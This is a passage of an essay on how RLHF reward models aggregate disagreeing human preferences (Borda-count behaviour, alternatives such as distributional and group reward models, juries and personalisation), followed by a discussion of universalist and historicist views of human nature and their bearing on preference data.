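If the reward model's predicted average win rate for an answer were too low, raising that answer's score would reduce the loss. At the best fit, every answer's predicted average must therefore equal its actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the answer that wins most often must have the highest score. In the poem example, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for the blunt reply, 0.3 for the mixed one and −1.2 for pure praise. These scores predict that the mixed reply will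 beat the blunt one 58% of the time and pure praise 82% of the time. The true figures are 40% and 100%, but the average is 70% in both cases.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each answer that training can set independently of the others. It also assumes a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single solution (the scores above ignore it). Real datasets are finite, and a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes constructed cases in which this sharing makes a reward model rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often it does. The Borda result is therefore best read as a tendency of the method rather than an exact description of any finished model.

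The result therefore depends on which answers the developer offers for comparison. The blunt reply wins if annotators never see pure praise, but the mixed reply wins if pure praise appears as often as the others. If the language model happens to write four nearly identical blunt replies, each of them wins 54% of its comparisons and the mixed reply only 52%, so a blunt reply wins again, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Language models often produce near-copies. Developers can give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but they then have to decide what counts as a resemblance. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) found that, in theory, RLHF can fall arbitrarily far short of the best achievable average benefit if developers don't draw the comparison pairs independently.

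The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If everyone who likes the blunt reply pretended to prefer pure praise to the mixed reply, the mixed reply's average would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and the blunt reply would win. Hired annotators rarely know how others are voting, so this is probably a bigger risk on public voting sites, where a group of users could coordinate.

Supporters of the Borda count like that it tends to pick compromises, while critics say it favours bland answers. In the poem example it picks the reply that nobody ranks last, which seems defensible. But it doesn't always protect minorities. With only two answers to choose from, it picked the one that left out the grants some students needed.

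### Other ways to handle disagreement

Developers have several alternatives, and they would treat the three replies to the poem differently.

| Method | Result for the poem | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Use the majority's choice for each pair | The blunt reply wins, because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40 | Any record of how large the minority was |
| Drop disputed pairs | Only "mixed beats praise" is left, so the blunt reply has no ranking | Evidence about contested questions |
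| Predict a spread of scores | The blunt reply gets a wide spread and the mixed one a narrower spread | A ready-made decision, since someone must choose how to use the spread |
| Train a reward model for each group | The blunt reply wins in one group and the mixed reply in the other | A common standard, and some of the data for each model |
| Protect the worst-off group | The mixed reply wins, because nobody ranks it last | Benefits to everyone else, however large |
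| Choose a jury of annotators | It depends on who is on the jury | Any claim that the procedure itself settled the matter |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that using majority labels is standard practice, and that the original release of HelpSteer2, one of their two datasets, left out the examples with the most disagreement. Reward models trained on majority labels favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every individual label made the models less confident overall but did not solve the problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in models that classify posts as hateful or merely offensive. It hypothesises that this finding extends to reward models, and acknowledges that a two-to-one split could just mean that one person misread the post.

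Ali and colleagues, who found that keeping every rating lowered toxicity more than a majority vote did, also tested other methods. Averaging the ratings for each answer lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. Using one rater's score lowered it by 0.146, slightly less than the majority vote, and keeping only unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039. The last figure is hard to interpret because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was probably small. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both leave one rating per answer. Unlike a majority label, though, an average changes when a minority objects. The experiments measured toxicity, not how fairly each method represents the raters.

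### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested these models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without labels showing which comparisons were which, and the models detected the conflict between the two goals. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

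The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer did well only if it was acceptable by both standards. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. That version was slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66% against 68%). Without the cautious scoring, it preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time, so the benefit came from scoring answers by the bottom of the range. A developer that does this gives annotators who object to an answer something close to a veto.

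Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models of this kind on disagreements between people. Their models were better at telling a disputed pair of answers from an undisputed one, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But comparisons alone don't determine the spread of scores. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the average scores could differ slightly with a narrow spread or greatly with a wide one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse labels of each answer's quality. Even a correct spread can mislead, because the non-attitudes that concern Ghafouri and colleagues also look like disagreement.

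### Models for groups and juries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues adapted general reward models to PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Canada. Their method focuses on choices that the general model got wrong, but gives less weight to those the model contradicted most strongly.

With a small reward model, average accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 58.6% to 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's data, and to 63.4% with the new method. With the more recent Tülu 3 reward model, it rose only from 62.6% to 63.0% at best. Gains this small are unsurprising if most disagreement lies within countries, as earlier surveys suggest. Oh and colleagues warn that national models can hide minorities within a country, and all their data was in English.

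When they trained the small model only on choices that the general model had got wrong, it correctly predicted 63% of such choices in new data but only 47% of all choices, which is worse than guessing. That is a good reason to limit the influence of unusual choices, some of which may be mistakes. But others may show where a country differs most, and the method uses a mainstream model to decide how much they count.

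Developers can group annotators by how often they agree with one another instead of by nationality. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tested this on subjective classification tasks and found that modelling these groups worked better than using majority labels or modelling each annotator separately.

Another approach trains a single model to do as well as possible for whichever group it fits worst. In practice, this protects the group whose choices are hardest to predict, which may not be the group with the most to lose. It can also leave everyone else much worse off. If an answer benefits 99% of people by 9 units each and harms the remaining 1% by 10 units each, a strict rule of protecting the worst-off would reject it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also points out that work on such methods leaves open what the training target measures when several answers are acceptable.

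Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of judges explicit. A model predicts how each annotator would judge an answer, the developer decides who sits on the jury, and the system adopts the jury's verdict. A developer worried about the Pell Grants could give most of the seats to low-income students. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compact way to model the jurors, in which each person's preferences are a weighted combination of a few shared scoring functions.

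The weak point of a simulated jury is its predictions of how each juror would judge. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual annotators tended to do better for people who agreed with others, and that having more data from a person made no statistically significant difference. The predictions are therefore likely to be least accurate for dissenters, whom a jury is supposed to include.

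### Must one product give one answer?

When people disagree, any single reply must go against someone's preference, but a developer selling one chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same reply. The chatbot could tell a student about Pell Grants if she mentions that money is tight. It could also show several answers, explain the disagreement, or vary its replies at random in proportion to people's preferences. Random variation preserves variety across many users, though it does little for a student who happens to get a reply that omits the grants.

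*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of users benefit only from one answer and half only from another. Any policy that treats all users alike, even one that picks between the answers at random, achieves an average benefit of 0.5, while a chatbot given each user's group can achieve 1.

Users belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups could produce 1,024 combinations to learn separately. Brodkey and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns one policy for all of them and gives every group, not only the worst-off, a guarantee relative to the best fixed policy for that group. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. Under a standard method that ignores groups, the worst-served group could have been 28% better off with its own best fixed policy, compared with 8% under the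 new algorithm. Coffee is much simpler than conversation, and the approach works only as well as the group labels predict what people want.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, which has led to calls for limits. Personalisation also doesn't settle disputes that affect someone other than the user. If annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should help people track a partner's phone, giving each user the answer they prefer would leave the partner without a say.

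## Is there a universal human nature? The historicist critique

People who prefer different replies may still want much the same things from life. If people everywhere shared the same basic values, a small group of annotators could in principle represent all of them. Universalists believe that people in all times and societies share a substantial set of traits or values. Historicists believe that what people are, and what they value, depends on their history and society.

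Both sides agree that people everywhere eat, talk and bring up children, and that they do so in very different ways. They disagree about how much these shared activities tell us about what anyone values.

### The case for universalism

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that "Mankind are so much the same, in all times and places" that history tells us nothing new about them. He thought history's main use was to reveal the constant principles of human nature. Hume was not consistent about this, as the Open University's *The Enlightenment* notes, but three years later he gave the view a good defence. He wrote that the Rhine flows north and the Rhône south, although both rise in the same mountains and obey the same gravity, because the ground slopes in different directions. Likewise, people with the same nature could develop opposite customs in different circumstances, so the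 variety of customs doesn't by itself count against universalism.

In the 1990s the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that natural selection gave all humans the same psychological mechanisms, which can produce different cultures because they respond to local conditions. They imagined jukeboxes that choose a song according to where they are. All the jukeboxes in one city would play the same song, and those in another city would play a different one. An observer might think the cities had separate musical cultures, even though the jukeboxes were identical.

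In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown lists what he believed all societies visibly have in common, including moral ideas about reciprocity, generosity, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse object in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that the book provides no data, so they treat its claims as hypotheses and test some similar ones themselves.

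### Seven values in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions, some evolved and some invented, to problems of cooperation. Genes for helping relatives can spread if the relatives, who carry many of the same genes, gain enough from the help. Two people who want the same thing can avoid a damaging fight if the weaker defers to the stronger, if they divide it, or if both accept that it belongs to whoever had it first. From arguments like these, the researchers derived seven kinds of behaviour that they expected people in every society to consider good.

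They tested this on an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of societies, usually by anthropologists who have lived in them. The archive covered 60 societies from around the world, including the Maasai, the Hopi, Highland Scots and Koreans. The researchers found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coders recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. The behaviour was presented as good in 961 of the 962 cases they recorded.

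| Behaviour | Examples the coders looked for | Societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death | 47 of 60 |
| Helping one's group | Working in a team, adopting local conventions | 44 |
| Reciprocating | Returning a favour, seeking revenge for an injury | 43 |
| Being brave | Withstanding pain, taking risks to help others | 32 |
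| Respecting superiors | Obeying people higher in a hierarchy | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | Compromising, sharing spoils equally or by effort | 9 |
| Respecting property | Not stealing, at least from one's own group | 54 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the victim. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

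This is strong evidence against John Locke, who claimed in 1690 that for almost every moral rule, there are whole societies that condemn it. It is weaker evidence that all societies hold all seven values, because the researchers found evidence of only 4.4 per society on average. They probably missed some values because of gaps in the records, since they found more values in societies with more text in the archive. But missing records aren't evidence that a society held a value.

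The coding may also have made approval easier to find. Coders were told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, so a passage that used one of these phrases only to describe who inherited a house could have added to the total. Curry and colleagues reply that coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, but never about whether it expressed approval or disapproval. Stricter coding would therefore probably have found fewer cases of approval, but not many societies that condemned the seven behaviours.

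In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked about people who reject one of the values, such as anarchists who see nothing good in obeying superiors. The researchers answered that they had looked for such views and found none, which suggests that such views are unusual. However, an ethnographer who describes what "the Hopi" value will usually report the prevailing norm and may leave out the people who dislike it. The survey is therefore better for comparing the prevailing norms of societies than the values of the people in them.

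### Why historicists start from particular societies

Historicists, by contrast, think that understanding someone requires knowing the society they lived in. Suppose two men in nineteenth-century Paris fight a duel over an insult. A physicist can explain the path of the bullet without knowing anything about Paris. To understand why the men fought, we have to know what honour meant to men of their class, who could insult whom, and what people would have said if one of them had stayed at home. A general human wish for respect is part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why they chose a duel over a lawsuit or a witty reply.

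The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey based a theory of the human sciences on this difference. He thought natural scientists explain events by general laws, while historians understand actions by their place in a life and a period. Johann Gottfried Herder had made a similar argument in 1774, when he criticised contemporaries for judging earlier ages by the standards of their own. He wrote that each nation has its centre of happiness within itself, as a sphere has its centre of gravity. A reader who finds a biblical patriarch's authority oppressive may be imagining it in a modern household, where it would serve no purpose.

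The argument so far is about method, and a universalist could accept it. Hume also needed to know the slope of the ground before he could explain the course of a river. Karl Marx made a bolder claim in 1845, in notes on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who had traced religion back to a human essence. Marx objected in his sixth thesis that this essence is really "the ensemble of the social relations", not an abstraction inside each individual.

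A labourer can want a fair day's wage only where people sell their labour by the day, so her society supplies both what she wants and the means of getting it. We could describe her wish more generally, as one for security or for a share of what she produces, but that description would also fit a medieval peasant who wanted to keep his strip of land. Marx himself still used general descriptions. In *Capital* he distinguished human nature in general from human nature as each historical period modifies it.

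The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset seems to have gone further. In *History as a System* (1936), he wrote that man has a history instead of a nature. A stone or a tiger has a nature that fixes what it can be, but people have to work out what to be, and the only fixed limit is what people have already been. For example, when a king returns after a revolution, his supporters can't be loyal in quite the way their grandparents were, because they know that subjects can get rid of a king.

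*"Man has no nature." An exam of Orteguian metaphysics* notes that readers have interpreted Ortega's sentence in several ways. Binder (2019), in *Jaspers and Ortega on the Historicity of Being Human*, takes him to mean that history itself is human nature, because being historical is what is most natural about people. On this reading, Ortega claims that everyone becomes who they are by responding to an inherited past, but this universal claim doesn't tell us what people will value.

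### Are universals either empty or untrue?

Half a century before the survey of 60 societies, the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued that nobody would find substantial universals by comparing customs. In *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, he gives religion as an example. The Aztecs tore hearts from living victims and the Zuni danced for rain. If we define religion as a person's most fundamental orientation to reality, both peoples had one, but we learn very little about either from the definition. If we add enough detail to describe what the Aztecs did, the definition no longer fits the Zuni.

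Geertz thought his colleagues often avoided this problem by making their universals vaguer. Clyde Kluckhohn, for instance, observed that the Zuni prized restraint while the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, encouraged showing off. Kluckhohn concluded that both held the same universal value, because each prized the norms of their own culture. Geertz called this "sheer evasion".

One part of the later survey is open to the same objection. Its coding guide counts adopting local conventions as a way of helping one's group, so praising a Zuni for restraint and praising a Kwakiutl for showing off could both have counted as evidence for a single shared value. The rest of the guide is more specific. Its values are still broad, but a society could reject them by condemning people who return favours or look after frail relatives, and the researchers found none that did.

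Geertz doubted that universals, even real ones, would be the most important facts about people. Sickle-cell anaemia is far from universal, he pointed out, yet it has taught scientists a great deal about human genetics. An unusual custom might similarly reveal more about human capacities than the fact that everyone has some kind of marriage. This is a good reason to study unusual customs, but a universalist can agree with it, since geneticists studied the disease to learn about processes that all humans share.

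Geertz's deeper argument starts from the fact that simple toolmaking and hunting began well over a million years before modern humans appeared. The brain therefore evolved among people who already depended on tools, teaching and, increasingly, symbols. If humans had evolved their bodies and brains first and acquired culture later, as an older view held, we could hope to find human nature by taking the culture away. Geertz concluded instead that humans are "incomplete or unfinished animals" who complete themselves through some particular culture, and that people without any culture would barely be able to function.

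He did not think culture determines all human behavior. People are born able to speak, he wrote, but they have to learn English. They may be born with a tendency to smile at pleasant things, but they learn how to smile sarcastically and when a smile is appropriate. The Balinese, for example, thought that smiling when nothing was funny was a sign of madness, and that Americans did it.

This argument counts against the idea that people have a fully formed nature underneath their customs. It is weaker against Tooby and Cosmides, because they also expect people to need input from their surroundings. An animal that evolved to depend on culture could still have evolved to learn some things more easily than others, such as whom to trust or how to recognise a cheat. How much natural selection has built in remains an empirical question.

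### The argument tested on fairness

The historicist case doesn't require that humans have nothing in common. We can set out its central argument in four steps, of which the first two are premises and the others follow from them:

1. Values get their specific content from the practices of a particular society.
2. These practices differ between societies and change over time.
3. A description of values that fits every society must therefore leave out that specific content.
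4. So it does not settle what any particular person values.

Suppose two people catch 40 fish, and one does three times as much of the work as the other. An equal division gives them 20 each, while a division by effort gives 30 to the one who worked more and 10 to the other. Both divisions could count as fair, so knowing that the division should be fair isn't enough to choose between them.

Social practices often determine which rule of fairness applies. Most of us would think it unfair for a parent to divide dinner among the children according to how much each had earned, but few people object when an employer pays someone more for working more hours. We know which rule applies because we know what families and jobs are like in our society. This supports the first premise.

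But practices don't supply all the content. In comments on the survey, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other for a shared payment. Players who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money by effort, while those who had done less thought an equal split was fairer. This suggests that self-interest affects which version of fairness a person favours. Curry and colleagues also cite research in which other primates reacted badly to unequal treatment, so some dislike of inequality may be older than any human practice. The first premise is safer if it is limited to the claim that practices supply much of a value's content.

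Practices change, but the second premise matters only if people's values change with them. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited the whole estate, while in many countries brothers and sisters now expect equal shares. Hume might answer that parents in both periods cared about the welfare of the family, and that only their circumstances changed. When a farm was too small to divide, leaving it to one child could have been the best way to keep the family fed.

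That explains why one child inherited the farm, but not why it went to the eldest son, even if he had a more capable sister. To explain this, we need to know what people believed about men, women and the family name. The universalist can add these beliefs to the list of circumstances, but they are largely moral beliefs about who deserves what. Once the circumstances include them, the claim that a society's values never changed becomes much less interesting.

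The survey illustrates the third step. Its coding guide counted a division of spoils as fair if it was equal, impartial or in proportion to effort. The definition had to be this broad because a narrower one would have fit the practice of only some societies. But under this definition, a society can count as valuing fairness whether it would give our hard-working fisherman 20 fish or 30.

Even this definition was hard to apply. When an independent coder checked the paragraphs, agreement about fairness was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.14). The researchers and the coder both initially found fairness in 22 paragraphs, but the coder found it in another 148, mostly because the coder counted sharing in general. The researchers meant to count only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. They resolved the disagreement by discussion, but it shows how much a claim about universal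 fairness depends on how fairness is defined.

The fourth step is sound as long as we don't overstate it. Knowing a universal value can help us narrow the possibilities, but not choose among them. If everyone approves of dividing disputed goods, we can expect people to object when the stronger fisherman takes the whole catch by force, but we can't tell which division they would want instead.

Shared values also have to be ranked before they can guide a choice. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies ranked them, but they had the impression that some put family before the wider group and others did the reverse. Without ties, seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Two Confucian philosophers who plainly valued both family and justice could disagree about which came first. In an example from the philosopher David Wong, Confucius said that a son should not report his father for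 stealing a sheep, while Xunzi later taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict.

### Do theories of human nature go out of date?

Much of what psychologists say about people in general is based on studies of a few societies. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called these societies WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, which had only 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as someone from outside the West.

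This matters more because Western students often had unusual results. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other. Researchers in the 1960s measured how much longer one line had to be before people saw the two as equal. American undergraduates needed a difference of about a fifth, the largest in any of the 16 societies studied, while San foragers from the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. One suggested explanation is that people who grow up among buildings with square corners learn to see such lines as cues to depth.

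Even a basic process like vision can therefore vary between societies. Henrich and colleagues leave open whether the differences they found come from culture, the physical environment or genes, and they expect a full comparison to reveal many similarities between people. But they argue that psychologists can't yet tell which findings are universal. They left personal values out of their review because researchers already expected these to vary, but they list fairness and moral reasoning among the areas in which they found substantial variation.

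Some of the differences may come from the tests themselves. In a published response, other researchers warned that people in different cultures may interpret the same experimental task differently. A player who is generous in an economic game might prefer equality in general, or might think the game resembles a local custom of giving gifts. The warning doesn't support claims of universality, though, because a difference in how people understand a game is also a cultural difference.

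A more diverse sample would solve the problem of studying only Western students, but not the one that the American psychologist Kenneth Gergen raised in *Social Psychology As History* (1973). He argued that theories in social psychology mostly describe dispositions people acquire from their culture, so the theories can become false when the culture changes. For example, the factors that predicted who would protest early in the Vietnam War were very different from those that predicted it later. If he was right, findings from even a perfectly representative sample of people alive in 1970 might not hold for people in 2030.

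Gergen also noted that people can read psychology and change their behaviour. Someone who learns that bystanders in a crowd often fail to help may make a point of helping next time. The theory would then become less accurate partly because people knew about it.

Critics replied that Gergen was wrong to focus on particular findings, such as what predicted protest in a certain year. They argued that we should expect those findings to change, but that the theory behind them might not. In *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"*, Melvin Manis suggested that fairly stable processes may operate on endlessly varied social content. Envy might work the same way whether a neighbour has more cattle or more followers online.

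In *Social Psychology, Science And History* (1976), Gergen answered that social life is complex enough to support almost any supposed regularity if researchers can interpret the results afterwards. If a man doesn't envy his richer neighbour, a defender of the theory can say that he doesn't compare himself with that neighbour, but a theory defended this way survives every test only because it no longer predicts anything.

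Gergen's objection applies to the survey of 60 societies in one respect. The survey's theory allows people to condemn a cooperative act when it conflicts with another form of cooperation, and Curry and colleagues used this to explain why the Chuuk admired bold thieves. But they had also named the seven behaviours in advance and looked for societies that condemned them. If several societies had simply despised bravery, the theory would have had a serious problem, so the objection doesn't apply to the survey as a whole.

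The French philosopher Michel Foucault extended the historical argument to the concept of human nature. In *The Order of Things* (1966), he argued that "man", as an object that the human sciences study, is a recent invention. Earlier scholars had written about people, but Foucault thought that scholars began only around the end of the eighteenth century to treat man as a being whose own life, labour and language both make knowledge possible and limit it. He added that this way of thinking could also disappear.

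A concept can be much newer than the thing it describes. Chemists first identified oxygen in the eighteenth century, but people had always breathed it. So Foucault's history can't show on its own that people lack a common nature. However, oxygen is unaffected by what chemists write, while people may come to see themselves in the terms that psychologists and economists use. Foucault gives us a reason to ask whether a supposed fact about human nature is partly a product of the science that describes it, but we would still have to examine the particular case to find out.

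### What historicism does not imply

Someone can think that history shapes values without accepting moral relativism, the view that a moral judgement can be correct only relative to a society or standpoint. Explaining how people came to believe something doesn't settle whether it is true. A historian can explain why slave owners in ancient Athens thought slavery fair and still conclude that they were wrong. To be a relativist, she would also have to believe that no standard outside Athens could count against their view.

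Geertz thought fear of relativism had driven anthropologists to bland universals, and he called this fear "a bogey". He also opposed extreme relativism, and criticised the anthropologist Ruth Benedict for the "strange conclusion" that whatever one group is inclined to do deserves the respect of another.

The survey of 60 societies doesn't settle the matter either. According to the paper, the results give no support to the more extreme versions of relativism, which is true if these include the claim that societies share no moral beliefs. But the data concern what people consider good, and slavery would not have been right even if every society had approved of it.

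The philosopher Karl Popper used "historicism" to mean the idea that social scientists should aim to predict the future by discovering laws or patterns of historical development. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked this idea, which he thought encouraged determinism and threatened open societies. Most historicists about human nature make no such predictions, and Gergen doubted that social psychologists could find lasting laws. Marx did make predictions about the course of history, and Popper attacked him for it. But the sixth thesis doesn't depend on those predictions, so someone could reject them and still accept that social relations shape what people want.

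### Does historicism refute itself?

The political philosopher Leo Strauss argued in *Natural Right and History* (1953) that historicism undermines itself. If all human thought belongs to a particular period and loses its validity when that period ends, then the same must be true of historicism. Historicists can avoid this only by exempting their own view, but then at least one thought is true for all time. There could be others, perhaps including truths about justice.

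This is a strong objection to the view that no belief can be true outside its own period. It does not apply to the weaker claim that beliefs have historical origins. Darwin could hardly have developed his theory of evolution in the tenth century, but that doesn't mean it was false then. The objection also does not apply to the four-step argument above, which is about what people value, not whether their beliefs are true.

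Strauss also denied that differing ideas of justice show that there is no justice by nature, since people may disagree about a question that has a right answer. He thought the history of philosophy shows people returning to the same fundamental problems, even when they propose different solutions. Curry and colleagues make a similar claim about everyday morality, where the recurring problems include how to treat relatives and what to do when two people want the same thing. A historicist can accept that the problems recur and still hold that we need to know a society's history to understand its solutions.

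### Strong and moderate historicism

Strong historicism holds that people's values have no common basis, so any similarity between two societies is due to contact or coincidence. Moderate historicism accepts that people share capacities, needs and recurring problems, but holds that the values they develop from these depend largely on their history. Ortega's famous sentence sounds like the strong version, while Geertz's argument is mostly moderate, since he accepted that genes still influence human behaviour, though in a more general way than they do in other animals.

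The strong version is hard to reconcile with the evidence. If history could produce any values, we would expect at least a few of the 60 societies to despise bravery or admire people who neglect their families. The researchers found none, and lenient coding probably doesn't fully explain that. Dilthey saw another difficulty when he wrote that interpreting other people would be impossible if everything about them were strange to us, and unnecessary if nothing were. Historians who explain a duel rely on modern readers knowing what it is like to feel insulted.

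Universalists can accept much of the moderate version. Curry and colleagues expect societies to give more weight to the values that help with the problems they face. Where people deal mostly with relatives, for instance, loyalty to family might matter more than fairness to strangers. If researchers could predict a society's moral priorities from facts such as family size, trade and the frequency of war, that would strongly support Hume's comparison with the rivers.

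The survey could not test this prediction because it recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it. Wong doubts that the idea of cooperation is precise enough to determine which values best suit a society's conditions. He also points out that some behaviour may become common for accidental reasons. If a prediction requires facts about a society's religion, inheritance laws and memory of past wars, the universalist will have to study its history just as the historicist does.

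For now, the moderate view fits the evidence best. If we meet two strangers who have just caught 40 fish, we can be fairly confident that both will care how they divide them, but we can't predict from human nature alone whether they will choose 20 each or 30 and 10. We would have to ask them, or find out how people share a catch where they live.

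## What follows from the historicist critique for preference data?

If we have to ask people how they would divide a catch of fish, preference data seems a sensible way to do it. Historicists object to what developers conclude from the answers. A developer who concludes that the labels show "human values" has to treat values as preferences that someone can measure in a few people and then combine, and this way of thinking about values has its own history.

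### How values became numbers

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of weighing outcomes to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook from 1662 that taught readers to consider both how good or bad an outcome would be and how likely it was. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed in this way. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, was the first to use such ideas quantitatively, in an essay published in 1931.

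In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers out of choices. Suppose a woman prefers a permanent job to a temporary one, and a temporary job to none. We score the permanent job 1 and unemployment 0, then offer her either the temporary job for certain or a gamble between the other two. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the permanent job, the temporary job scores 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency will choose as if maximising the average of these scores. These rules include being able to compare any two options and having preferences that never run in a cycle.

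We can't tell from these scores whether she wants the permanent job more than her neighbour wants his, because the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi nevertheless argued for adding people's scores together. If everyone's preferences obey the rules, everyone shares the same beliefs, and society's preferences also obey the rules and match any preference that everyone shares, then society's score must be a weighted sum of individual scores. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal. But equal weights mean little until someone decides how to compare the scales. Suppose a policy raises one person's score by 0.4 and lowers another's by 0.3, so the total rises by 0.1. If we double the second person's scale, her loss becomes 0.6 and the total falls by 0.2.

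Reinforcement learning took its idea of reward from psychologists who studied animal behaviour, and much of its mathematics from engineers. Engineers can usually define success, such as using as little energy as possible. Lambert and colleagues point out that RLHF keeps the mathematics but replaces such a goal with a model of people's preferences, for which nobody can state the best possible result. Developers must therefore assume, among other things, that choices between pairs of answers are a suitable basis for human values, and that a reward model remains a good target even though preferences change.

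Long before RLHF, some economists doubted that people's choices reveal everything they want. Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want a cigarette. If we record only what she smokes, we miss that wish. This history shows that developers inherited simplifying assumptions from problems much better defined than conversation, though it doesn't prove that measuring preferences is a mistake.

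### What a preference leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "preferentist" for the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should satisfy them. One of the paper's objections to this view is that preference is a "thin" concept, which expresses only that one option is better than another, whereas "thick" concepts such as kindness and honesty also describe what they judge.

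An annotator's reason for a choice matters when a model is used on a new case. Suppose she picks a warm reply to a nervous presenter over a brisk one because she thinks it is kind. The label records only that she preferred the warm reply. If the next user has a pan of oil on fire, anyone who knew that she cared about kindness would see that the kind reply is now a short list of instructions, but they couldn't infer this from the label alone.

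Some options are also hard to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. She may have no preference without finding the two equally good. If they were equally good to her, an extra hundred dollars in one country should make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A single score for each option can't represent this.

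The objection to treating preferences as fixed and private comes closest to historicism. People learn, change their minds and take on the norms of those around them. They also adapt to what is available, so a girl whose village has never sent a daughter to school may say she doesn't want to go. A system that satisfied her stated preference would help keep the village's girls out of school.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one thing against another. They also think that RLHF is usually better than the theory behind it, because annotators mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, such as whether it is helpful, rather than what would be best for them overall. So they propose that developers openly align an AI system with the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant,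 and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

Aligning an AI assistant with standards negotiated for its role avoids claiming that a few annotators have revealed what humanity values. But what people expect of a role changes over time. A good Victorian servant would rarely have corrected his employer, whereas many people now want an AI assistant to correct them. The standards would therefore need renegotiating from time to time. Until someone organises the negotiation, annotators will go on applying standards that companies wrote.

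### One value, many situations

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, draw on feminist theories of knowledge to argue that values are "situated". They describe three ways in which people who share a value can still differ, and use hate speech to illustrate them:

- **Interpretation.** Some people consider it hate speech to blame immigrants for all of a country's problems, while others hear a political opinion.
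- **Means.** One person uses a slur, and another politely suggests that certain people don't belong.
- **Ranking.** People who agree that a remark is hateful may still disagree about whether free speech matters more.

Arzberger and colleagues' argument resembles the historicist argument about fairness, except that one person's preferences can also change within a week. In their main example, an annotator under acute stress asks a chatbot how to cope. She picks the sympathetic answer over the practical one because she needs comfort that day. The dataset doesn't record her stress, so the model is trained as if she generally preferred sympathy. They recommend recording annotators' situations and reasons, and asking users about theirs once the system is in use.

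The example is hypothetical, and it is hard to say how often such things happen. Arzberger and colleagues describe a situation as an almost infinite number of factors, which no form could record, but they add that many situations have a lot in common, so developers needn't treat each one separately. That seems right, but someone still has to find out which factors matter. They also say that their approach needs a normative basis, such as the greatest happiness for the greatest number. That principle is meant to apply in every situation, so even people who think values are situated may need a general standard for deciding which differences to respect.

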